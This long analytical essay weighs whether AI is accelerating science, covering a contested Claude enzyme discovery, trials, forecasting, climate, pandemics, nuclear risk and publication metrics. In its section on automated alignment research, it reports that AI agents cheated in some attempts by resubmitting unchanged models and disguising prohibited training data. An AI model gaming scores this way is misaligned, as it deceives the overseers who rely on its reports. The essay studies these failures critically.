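In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences for one type of enzyme and picked 20 examples to examine more closely. One agent noticed a row of short repeated sequences beside the gene for one of these enzymes, in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, and Amodei suggested that the new system might also become a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". People carried out all the laboratory experiments, and nobody yet knows what the system does.

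Within days of Anthropic's announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told reporters that his group had been studying these enzymes since he found them in 2022. He says the group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. The group had not published its work, but Mestre had used Claude for the previous three years and had uploaded drafts of his thesis to it. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

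Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team has no access to them. Mestre admits in elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* that he cannot prove Claude used his files. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists already knew of the sequences and steered the agents towards them, but he has not shown that either.

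If Mestre's dates are right, Claude was not the first to find the system. This alone would not mean that Claude copied him, since two groups can find the same pattern in the same public data. Amodei says a Stanford team also independently described a comparable system. If the agents used only public data, their speed is impressive regardless of who was first, because they did in less than a day what Anthropic estimates would take an expert weeks or months.

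Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by releasing the agents' full instructions and logs and letting an outsider search Claude's training data for Mestre's drafts. Without such records, nobody can tell how much credit for a discovery belongs to an AI and how much to the people whose work it may have seen. Even by Anthropic's account, people chose the type of enzyme and asked for interesting new examples.

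### Would better drugs need shorter trials?

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman argues that laboratories and institutions limit the speed of biomedical research. A grant takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, mice with the right genes take many months to breed, and ethics committees and contracts between universities add delays. If reading and forming hypotheses take up 5 per cent of a project, then by Amdahl's law doing both instantly would save at most 5 per cent of the total time.

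One of Blekhman's examples is Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says it can go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. Blekhman credits the speed to the company's own animal facility, experiments approved in advance and vets on standby. But the example also shows that a determined company can remove many of the delays he lists, and a superintelligence could presumably help more laboratories do so. Blekhman wants institutions to start removing these delays now.

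Amodei's reply is that better drugs would make trials themselves faster. In an interview early in 2026 he speculated that trials might "take one year" once AI designs better drugs, as Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, reports. Statistics partly support him. Suppose a trial compares two equal groups, and researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual level of significance. The number of patients they need in each group is about

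*n* = 16 × (*σ*/*d*)<sup>2</sup>,

where *d* is the drug's average effect and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. If lung capacity varies by 200 millilitres and a drug improves it by 50, each group needs 256 patients. If a better drug improves it by 100, each group needs only 64. Doubling the effect cuts the number of patients to a quarter.

If the hospitals together recruit 20 patients a month and follow each for a year, the first trial takes about 38 months and the second about 18, which is nearly half as long, not a quarter. The second trial could finish in about nine months only if three months of treatment were enough to show the benefit. A reader's comment at Asimov Press describes the most favourable case, in which every patient is perfectly healthy after a few months and nobody needs 15 years of studies to see that the drug works.

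A drug with a very large effect can be approved quickly. In an early trial of the leukaemia drug imatinib, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of 54 patients on an adequate dose, and the FDA approved the drug in 2001, less than three years after the first patient took it. But imatinib blocks a single abnormal protein that drives the disease. Most common chronic diseases have many causes, and nobody knows whether any drug, even one designed by a superintelligent AI, could have as large an effect on them.

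Trials also need a minimum number of patients to test safety. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives the drug to 64 people has only a 6 per cent chance of seeing a case. A 95 per cent chance requires about 3,000 people. In practice, a large effect may not shrink a trial much. For zasocitinib, the standard formula for percentages gives about 54 patients per group as enough to detect its advantage in clearing skin, but Takeda enrolled more than 300 per group. The company could not know the effect in advance, and it also wanted to measure side effects and other benefits.

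Teslo doubts that intelligence is the main thing missing. In a passage quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution, she points out that good laboratory and animal models of osteoporosis exist, yet the cost of large trials still discourages companies from developing drugs for it. She also argues that AI can design good drugs only after learning from detailed data on people, especially from small early trials. If so, speeding up future trials with AI will require data from today's slow ones, and making small trials cheaper would help AI as well as patients.

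AI can already make an occasional trial unnecessary. Sanofi says an AI-based analysis let it skip a dose-finding study for an asthma drug, which saved at least a year. Funding and faster regulatory review can speed up the remaining trials. In 2020 the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine against COVID-19 went from its first trial to emergency authorisation in about eight months, although more than 43,000 people took part in the main study. Governments had ordered doses in advance, regulators reviewed data as they arrived, and the virus was so common that 170 participants fell ill within a few months. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease could have the same funding and regulatory support, but its developers would still have to wait years for enough people in the placebo group to become ill, unless they found an earlier sign that reliably predicts the disease.

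## Estimates and field results on climate, pandemics and risks from AI

A discovery lowers a global risk only if people build or adopt what it makes possible. A vaccine that passes every trial, for example, protects nobody in a country that cannot get it. For some risks, rival governments must also agree to act together. What a superintelligence could do about a risk therefore depends on whether the main obstacle is a lack of knowledge, deployment or agreement.

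### Weather forecasts in daily use

AI already helps people cope with a changing climate by improving weather forecasts, and its contribution is easy to measure because forecasters can soon compare each forecast with the actual weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run an AI model alongside its physics-based one since 25 February 2025. The physics model solves equations for the movement of air and heat, whereas the AI model learned from decades of weather data. According to ECMWF (2025), the AI model uses about a thousandth as much energy as the physics model to make a forecast.

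ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the AI model's errors are 5 to 15 per cent smaller than the physics model's for most variables, in forecasts up to 15 days ahead. ECMWF built both models, so it has little reason to favour either. The AI model predicts the paths of tropical cyclones much better but tends to underestimate their strength. It also works on a coarser grid, with points 31 kilometres apart instead of 9, so ECMWF still needs the physics model for local detail.

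Google DeepMind's model does better on cyclone strength. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to the company's *WeatherNext* (2026). The company ran these tests itself, but forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have used the model since 2025, and their operations chief, Dan Brown, considers it one of their best tools. He also warns in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs, so specialists have to decide which to trust.

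A 2026 global study by Zhang and colleagues compared two different kinds of forecast, so it is weaker evidence than it seemed that AI cannot predict record-breaking weather. Many forecasters had doubted that it could, because it learns from the past. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 40 degrees, and the record is 39. An AI model trained to minimise its average squared error predicts the mean, 38, and so never forecasts a record. A single run of a physics model gives either 36 or 40, so it forecasts a record half the time, although it contains no more information about tomorrow.

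*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles, sets of forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes, for heat over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics ensemble, but only 9 to 17 per cent were higher than every forecast from Google's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's misses to about the same level, though the AI remained more accurate overall. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports a similar AI advantage for most weather variables. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between studies to how heavily each test penalises misses and false alarms. The worry that AI forecasts miss record extremes now looks exaggerated, at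 least for heat.

Chaos in the atmosphere will eventually limit further gains in forecasting, and a warning helps only people who can act on it. In 1970, a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Cyclone Sidr, which was at least as strong, killed about 3,400 there in 2007. By then the country had built shelters and trained tens of thousands of volunteers to carry warnings between villages. A forecast cannot protect buildings in the same way. DeepMind's model helped the Hurricane Center warn Jamaica about Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, but the storm still caused damage equal to about 41 per cent of the country's annual output.

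### Fusion and new materials

AI could also help develop cleaner sources of energy. In a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, magnets confine a gas so hot that its atoms have lost their electrons, and disturbances can grow within milliseconds. Princeton researchers tested an AI control system called PACMAN in five experiments on a tokamak in San Diego. SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun* reports that PACMAN measures the gas, predicts its behavior and adjusts the machine about every 20 milliseconds, whereas a person needs seconds. Cadena 3's *Una IA logra controlar plasma de fusión más rápido que los humanos* reports that the system predicted one instability 200 milliseconds in advance and prevented it. Ordinary controllers detect this instability only after it has begun.

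The company Next Step Fusion says it controlled magnetic coils on the same tokamak with an AI that had learned in a simulation (NS Energy's *AI Brings Smarter Control to Fusion*). This approach could save scarce experimental time. But a power station also needs walls that survive years of neutron bombardment and a way to produce tritium, a fuel that hardly exists in nature. Engineers can test these fully only in machines that nobody has built yet, and building and testing such machines can take decades. The members of ITER, the international test reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and, under the schedule announced in 2024, will start experiments with tritium in 2039.

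AI can propose new materials much faster than anyone can make them. In 2023 Google DeepMind's program GNoME proposed 2.2 million crystal structures and rated about 380,000 of them as stable. Laboratories had independently made 736 of these. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. A battery maker also needs to know whether a material is cheap to produce and survives thousands of charges, which a prediction of stability doesn't establish.

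### How much carbon AI could save

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Green and intelligent* that by 2035 AI could prevent 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions a year in three sectors, or roughly 6 to 10 per cent of current world emissions. This is the best-known estimate of AI's effect on emissions, and it depends mainly on how many people adopt existing technologies.

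| Sector | Assumed effect of AI | Billion tonnes avoided in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Grids use up to 20 per cent more output from each solar panel and wind turbine. | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Alternative proteins taste better and, in the higher case, cost no more than meat and milk. | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | More people share vehicles, and electric ones become cheaper and easier to charge. | 0.5 to 0.6 |

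To estimate adoption, they rated each clean technology on cost, appeal and availability, and used the history of similar technologies to convert the ratings into a market share. They then raised the ratings by the amount they judged AI could contribute. The estimate in tonnes therefore depends on that judgement, not on any measured effect of AI.

The upper end of the range requires alternative proteins to reach 50 per cent of the market, compared with 8 to 14 per cent without AI, but US shops have sold less plant-based meat since about 2021. The figure for electricity also looks high. AI cannot increase the amount of sunlight, so most of the gain would have to come from power that grid operators now turn away because they cannot use it. In most large markets, that is well under a tenth of solar and wind output, although the share tends to rise as countries build more solar and wind farms.

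Stern and colleagues left out "rebound" effects, which occur when people use more of something because it has become cheaper. They also did not count AI that helps polluting industries, for instance by finding oil. These omissions could make their estimate too high. But they covered only about half of world emissions and considered only AI as it was then, so the estimate could also be too low.

They compare these savings with 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes of extra emissions from data centres. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total. In 2025 it expected them to use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. At the world's average emissions per unit of electricity, the 2024 consumption would account for almost 0.2 billion tonnes. An analysis by the research firm Cleanview, cited by The Straits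 Times, found that planned US data centres will run largely on natural gas.

AI saves more emissions than data centres produce in every combination of the published ranges. But if the gain in electricity were only a quarter as large and alternative proteins contributed nothing, AI would save about one billion tonnes, which emissions from data centres could cancel out. Those emissions are much more certain than the savings, because companies are already building the data centres, while many of the savings require millions of people to change what they eat and how they travel.

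### Who builds and who pays

In 2021 the IEA estimated that almost half the cuts needed for net-zero emissions by 2050 would come from technologies not yet on the market. In 2023 it lowered the figure to about 35 per cent because more technologies had become available, which means most of the cuts would come from technologies already on the market. Stern and colleagues still give the 2021 figure.

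Poor countries also need money to build clean energy. Africa has about 60 per cent of the world's best sites for solar power but received less than 2 per cent of investment in clean energy in 2023, according to Stern and colleagues. Interest rates explain part of the gap. Suppose a solar farm costs $1 million per megawatt, runs for 25 years and produces 1,752 megawatt-hours a year for each megawatt. If its owner borrows at 5 per cent, the farm must earn about $40 per megawatt-hour to repay the loan. At 12 per cent, which is more typical of a poor country, the same farm must earn $73.

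AI might lower that interest rate. Stern and colleagues suggest that it could combine data on how past projects turned out, which would help lenders who now overestimate the risk to judge it more accurately. AI could not lower the rate where the risk is real, for example because a state-owned utility often fails to pay its bills.

Countries also disagree about who should pay for emissions cuts that benefit everyone. Suppose avoiding a tonne of emissions costs a country $50 and spares the world $200 of damage. If the country would suffer a tenth of that damage, it spends $50 to save itself $20, so it has no selfish reason to act alone. If a discovery reduces the cost to $15, the country gains even if nobody else acts. A superintelligence could therefore remove some disagreements by making clean technologies cheap enough. Solar power is already cheap enough in many places, since the price of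 panels fell by about 90 per cent in the 2010s. Countries would still disagree about paying poor countries for damage that has already happened.

### Vaccines, antibodies and early warning

Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists released the virus's genome. US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months. The design was quick because researchers had studied related viruses for years and knew how to stabilise the protein the vaccine needed to copy. AI could save more time by doing similar preparation for every family of viruses likely to cause a pandemic.

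In 2022 South Korea approved SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine built on a protein particle that University of Washington researchers designed by computer. In its main trial, it produced about three times as many virus-blocking antibodies as AstraZeneca's vaccine.

AI can also design antibodies, proteins that attach to a virus and can stop it from infecting cells. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported that it had tested no more than 20 designs against each of 52 targets and that, for half of the targets, at least one design attached. Older methods usually screen many thousands of candidates. In another 2025 study, AI agents at Stanford designed 92 small antibodies against the coronavirus, and two of them attached better to recent variants. None of these tests was in patients. Viruses also change, and by January 2023 US regulators had stopped the use of all the antibody drugs that targeted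 the coronavirus because they were too weak against new variants. A model trained only on data from before 2020 later predicted such changes about as well as laboratory experiments did, so it might help designers anticipate some of them.

Early warning helps most when an outbreak grows quickly. If cases double every three days, starting the response nine days earlier means dealing with an outbreak one eighth the size. On 30 December 2019 ProMED, a network on which people share reports of disease, sent out a warning about unusual pneumonia in Wuhan. The next day the company BlueDot, whose software scans news reports in many languages, warned its clients. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January, and most European governments waited until March to restrict daily life. The delay came mostly after the warnings, so better detection could not have prevented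 most of it.

People may also have reasons not to look for an outbreak, and an AI can only analyse samples that someone has collected. Bird flu probably spread among US dairy cattle for several months before officials confirmed it in March 2024, and many farmers were reluctant to test their herds.

Vaccines then have to reach people. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose against COVID-19. In May 2025 the members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement, but they postponed the hardest question, which was how countries that share virus samples would get access to the resulting vaccines.

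### When the same knowledge helps an attacker

Knowledge of how diseases work can help an attacker as well as a doctor. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei lists misuse for destruction among five dangers of powerful AI and asks what terrorists could do with the help of millions of obedient geniuses. He reports that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested its models might already double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas, so the company added extra safeguards. According to the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed scientific assessment published in February 2026, several developers did the same in 2025 after tests could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons.

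"Could not rule out" is much weaker than "showed". The novice trial described earlier found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models in laboratory work. Its results are compatible with a doubling of success but not a tripling.

Until now, few people have had both the skill and the wish to cause a pandemic. If one person in a million would cause one given the skill, the expected number of attackers among 10,000 skilled people is 0.01. If AI gave 100 million people the skill, the expected number would be 100. Real attackers would also need materials and practice, so these numbers only illustrate why giving more people the skill matters more than making experts slightly better.

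Defenders are at a disadvantage because an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Developers can block dangerous requests, but users can often remove such safeguards from models they run on their own computers. Some defences, such as good masks and cleaner indoor air, work against any airborne disease. People already know how to make both, so they mostly need to be deployed.

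### AI that works on AI safety

A superintelligence would itself be a risk if it pursued something other than what people wanted. Alignment research tries to prevent this, and AI has begun to do some of it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures:

- agreeing with a user's false belief
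- obeying a harmful request that comes in disguise
- following instructions hidden in the data a model is processing
- acquiring power or access by covert or harmful means
- lying under pressure
- making claims that the source does not support
- treating people differently because of their demographic group
- revealing personal information
- exploiting a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what the user wants
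- answering confidently without knowing

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways to retrain a small open model, tried them out and shared the results. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents' score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before).

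A method that raises honesty from 60 to 80 out of 100 scores 0.5 because it closes half the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined scores from several tests using the geometric mean, so a method that left even one test unimproved scored zero overall. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test that the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, at about $4 an hour for each agent, compared with $150 for a person. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods received scores with random errors, the highest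 score would on average be too high by about 2.6 standard deviations of those errors. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents did no better when they started from the human ideas, which suggests they did not need that help on these tasks.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours retraining an early version of the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The retrained model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been working to raise that same audit score, so the 65 per cent probably overstates the improvement.

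The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly they resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but some tried to disguise prohibited training data. Opus 4.8 made the final decision on what counted as cheating, so the count excludes any cheating it overlooked in its own work.

All ten failures had tests before the agents began. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) covers research that has no such test, so people have to judge whether an argument is sound. Even AIs doing this research honestly could produce a convincing safety case with a serious error that neither they nor the people notice, and developers would then wrongly trust the next system. More AI reviewers might not help, because copies of one model can miss the same errors.

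Lean's kernel checks each step of a proof, so mathematicians can accept a proof from an AI they do not trust. Nobody has a comparable checker for the claim that a new AI system is safe. Until someone finds one, people would have to rely on AI for the research meant to show whether it is reliable.

### Nuclear war

Governments have known for decades how to dismantle nuclear weapons and check that others do the same. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today. New START, the last treaty that limited the US and Russian arsenals, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, even though both countries knew how to count each other's missiles.

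AI can improve treaty verification. An international network of sensors monitors for nuclear explosions, and researchers in California wrote a program that missed about 60 per cent fewer seismic events than the network's earlier automatic software. But the test-ban treaty that the network supports opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, because nine of the countries that must ratify it have not done so. Better verification could make a treaty easier to accept, since some governments refuse to sign what they cannot check, but it would not persuade a government that wants to keep its weapons.

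There is also some evidence that AI can help people agree. In a 2024 Google DeepMind study, small groups in Britain discussed political questions, and an AI wrote statements meant to express their common ground. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The participants were volunteers with little at stake, whereas governments in a nuclear negotiation have reason to hide what they would accept.

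The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this limits any mediator, however intelligent. Suppose one country would give up a missile for a concession worth at least some amount between 0 and 100, and another would offer a concession worth up to some amount in the same range. Each country knows only its own amount, and all amounts are equally likely. If nobody outside adds money and both countries are free to walk away, even the best possible procedure reaches a deal only when the second country's maximum exceeds the first country's minimum by 25 or more. It misses about 44 per cent of the deals that would benefit both.

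A mediator could escape this limit if it could inspect both countries' secrets and reveal only what the deal required. An AI might do that better than a person, because the two sides could delete it afterwards. But each side would first have to be sure that the other had not tampered with it, which again requires a way to check an AI. The two countries would also have to believe that the deal would survive a change in their relative power, which no mediator can guarantee.

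AI could make nuclear war more likely by finding hidden weapons. Countries keep missiles on submarines so that an enemy cannot destroy them all in a surprise attack. If an enemy has an independent 10 per cent chance of locating each of ten submarines, its chance of finding all ten is one in ten billion. At 90 per cent for each, that chance rises to 35 per cent. A government that feared its submarines could be found might fire early in a crisis, even if the fear was mistaken.

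### Where a discovery would be enough

A discovery can lower a risk almost by itself when it makes the safer choice cheaper or easier for the people choosing. Cheap clean energy could do this, as could an easily made drug that works against many viruses. Discoveries help much less when people have to share costs or trust a rival, and some increase the danger.

| Risk | What mainly limits its reduction | What discovery alone could do | How a superintelligence could raise the risk |
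|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Deployment, and agreement on who pays | Make clean technologies cheaper than polluting ones | Use more electricity and make fossil fuels easier to find |
| Natural pandemics | Deployment, and some missing knowledge | Prepare vaccines and drugs before an outbreak | Probably very little |
| Deliberate pandemics | Deployment of defences, and control of access | Provide better defences, if people install them in time | Give many more people the ability to attack |
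| AI that pursues the wrong goals | Knowledge of how to check an AI | Find a reliable way to check, if people can verify that it works | Be the source of the risk |
| Nuclear war | Agreement | Very little | Expose hidden weapons and make a first strike more tempting |

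## Publication data, surveys and forecasts: whether science as a whole has sped up

Scientists who use AI publish more papers than those who don't, but the data so far do not show that science as a whole is gaining knowledge faster. Knowledge is hard to measure, partly because it has no unit, so researchers count papers, citations or patents instead. AI can change all of these numbers without adding to what people know.

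### What the usual measures count

A count of papers would include 722 from OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release but omit Alpöge's Riemann proof, because he released code instead of a paper. Citations show which papers other researchers notice, but researchers also cite papers to criticise them. Companies take out patents partly to block competitors, and keep some of their best ideas secret. Economic productivity comes closer to measuring useful results, but it also changes for reasons unrelated to science, and a discovery may take decades to affect it.

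One score tries to measure how far a paper displaces earlier work. Among later papers, let *a* be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only its references. The score is

(*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*).

If these numbers are 60, 30 and 10, the paper scores 0.3. The average score has fallen for decades, which some researchers interpret as a decline in breakthroughs. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?* that AlphaFold does not count as disruptive on this score. Longer reference lists would lower the average even if science had not changed. Suppose a later paper has a 1 per cent chance of citing each of an earlier paper's references. Its chance of citing at least one of them is 18 per cent if there are 20 references and about 40 per cent if there are 50.

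Expert judgement is probably a better guide, but it comes late. About 90 per cent of the discoveries that won Nobel prizes in 1970 had appeared in the previous 20 years, compared with 50 per cent in 2015. Either major discoveries have become rarer or committees take longer to recognise them. If recognition is slower, the prizes may not show how good a year 2026 was for science until the 2040s.

### Scientists who use AI publish more

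*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. The researchers trained a language model to identify from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. It found about 311,000 (0.75 per cent), most of which used methods older than chatbots. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations.

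Much of that gap could exist even if AI had no effect. Hao and colleagues count scientists as AI users if they have published a paper that used AI, and prolific scientists have more chances to do so. If a random 0.75 per cent of all papers used AI, a scientist with five papers would have a 4 per cent chance of counting as a user, and one with fifty would have a 31 per cent chance. The gap remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes a real effect more likely. But scientists who take up AI may also have more money or ambition, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause.

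Hao and colleagues also found that papers using AI covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics than other papers. They had a model place each paper in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together, then compared the widths of the regions occupied by samples of AI and non-AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 per cent less likely to cite one another. They think AI draws scientists towards topics with plentiful data, which fits AlphaFold's history. Yet any group of papers that share a method might cover a narrower range than a mixed group, so the comparison does not show that science as a whole has narrowed, especially when fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI.

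Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied chatbots and similar tools specifically. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024 and estimated from word choice which abstracts a language model had helped to write. They treated an author's first paper with a flagged abstract as the moment of adoption, and compared the author's output before and after it with the output of similar authors who had not adopted. Adopters' output rose by 36 per cent in the main repository for physics, mathematics and computer science, 53 per cent in the one for biology and 60 per cent in the one for social science.

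The gains reached 89 per cent for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. Authors with European names in English-speaking countries gained 24 to 46 per cent, so much of the increase probably came from easier writing in English. Easier writing is a benefit if good results reach readers sooner. But Kusumegi and colleagues say that their study does not establish cause either. Someone about to finish several papers has more reason to ask a chatbot for help, and more papers in which the researchers can detect its use. Adoption may therefore coincide with a rise in output that would have happened anyway.

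Editors are losing prose as a rough but quick guide to quality just as they receive more papers. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to pass peer review if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely to pass if they were AI-assisted. Physicists who receive polished theories of gravity face a similar problem.

Kusumegi and colleagues found no sign that language models narrow what scientists read. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, people who came to the physics repository through Bing opened books 26 per cent more often, relative to those who came through Google. They also opened newer and less-cited papers. This is better evidence of cause than the figures on output because Microsoft, rather than the scientists, chose the date of the change, though the mix of people using Bing may also have changed. The finding does not contradict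 Hao and colleagues, because scientists can read more widely while those who use AI as a research method concentrate on the same large datasets.

### All papers, before and after ChatGPT

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They looked for overall changes after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so they did not have to decide who uses AI. Of 14,484 common words, 796, such as "underscore", became markedly more frequent and 199, such as "good", less frequent. Most other trends continued as before. The range of topics stayed almost constant in physics and mathematics. In computer science it had been shrinking since 2015, and it shrank slightly more slowly after 2021.

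The data from Bekkerman and colleagues also show that before-and-after comparisons can easily mislead. Biomedical papers seemed to become much more alike after 2022, mostly because journals had been standardising their formats. Most of this change, which looked like an effect of AI, disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about licences, authors' roles and similar matters. They attribute a 2023 jump in the number of biomedical papers from Asia mostly to recovery from the pandemic, but they do link faster growth in the number of computer science and physics papers to language models.

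This is the best of the three studies for judging science as a whole, and it shows little sign of either a boom or a decline. However, it measures writing, so it could miss a great discovery reported in ordinary words and an ordinary format. Its data also end in 2025, before the proofs of 2026.

### The disavowed study

A randomised comparison inside a working laboratory would be much better evidence of cause. For six months people thought they had one, in a paper posted in November 2024 by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It described an unnamed US company that had supposedly introduced an AI tool to more than 1,000 researchers in random order. The paper claimed that teams with AI found 44 per cent more new materials, filed 39 per cent more patents and produced 17 per cent more product innovations, according to The Decoder's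 *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*.

The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor had championed the paper, and newspapers reported it widely. Acemoglu and Autor later came to doubt the data and took their concerns to the university, which began a confidential review in early February 2025. In the months before MIT commented publicly, the research service of the US Congress and the European Central Bank both referred to the paper, according to the dates in Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

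MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (16 May 2025) said the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT cited privacy law as its reason for not disclosing the review's conclusions. The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* argues that the data were probably invented, because hardly any company studies materials as different as metal alloys and biological materials on that scale, though the blog's author admits this is an inference. "There is no world where this makes any sense," Autor said, according to The Wall Street Journal's *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*.

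The paper seemed to supply the evidence that publication data lack, but readers could not check it because they did not know which company it described. Acemoglu and Autor said they spoke out because the paper was already affecting projections of what AI would do for science. Any estimate that relies on its figures now has to be redone without them.

### Whether more papers slow science down

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that AI could slow science. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but measures of progress stayed level or fell. In one survey, scientists judged Nobel-winning discoveries from the prize's early decades about as important as those from later decades, when far more people were doing research.

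They suspect that the number of papers being published is part of what slows progress. Scientists can read only so many a year, so when too many appear, they fall back on those they already know and new ideas go unnoticed. Universities also reward frequent publication, which makes it risky to spend years on a difficult project that might yield a single paper. If they are right, AI that makes papers easier to produce will slow progress further.

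Other explanations lead to the opposite prediction. If ideas are getting harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues argue, more thinking should help. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this is the full explanation, because new fields such as genetics and computer science keep providing easier problems. Noahpinion cites a third explanation, a 2024 estimate by the economists Ekerdt and Wu that the average ability of US researchers fell by 37 to 53 per cent as the profession expanded and took in less able people. AI systems as good as the best scientists would remove that limit. Noahpinion also argues that AI can read the whole literature, so a good idea no longer depends on a busy person coming across it.

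A reader objected in a comment that the essay discusses AI similar to the language models of July 2025, whereas company leaders are making predictions about very different future systems. This is a good reply to the essay's warnings about mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor report that errors in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields, and a more capable AI should make fewer errors and catch more of other people's. The objection is a weaker reply to their point about careers, because a university that promotes people for the number of their papers will get more papers however capable AI becomes.

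### Illusions of understanding

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that accurate predictions could prolong belief in a wrong theory. Astronomers who believed that the planets circle the Earth kept their model accurate by adding small circles, called epicycles, to the orbits, and AI might help other sciences patch wrong theories just as successfully. The history is less one-sided than the essay suggests, because better data and predictions also helped the right theory win. Galileo saw in 1610 that Venus goes through a full set of phases, which the old model could not explain, and Kepler's planetary tables of 1627 were far more accurate than earlier ones.

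In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett described three ways AI could make scientists believe they understand more than they do. A scientist may mistake a model's accurate predictions for an explanation. Scientists in a field may think they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test. And scientists may treat AI as objective although its training data reflect particular people's choices. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits shows how the first mistake could happen, since anyone who saw only its predictions might have assumed it had learned the law of gravity.

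Messeri and Crockett warned of a risk but did not measure how common it is. Researchers could measure it by asking scientists to work on a problem with or without AI, rate how well they understand the result, and then predict an unfamiliar case without help. If those who had used AI rated their understanding higher but predicted worse, that would suggest AI had given them an illusion of understanding.

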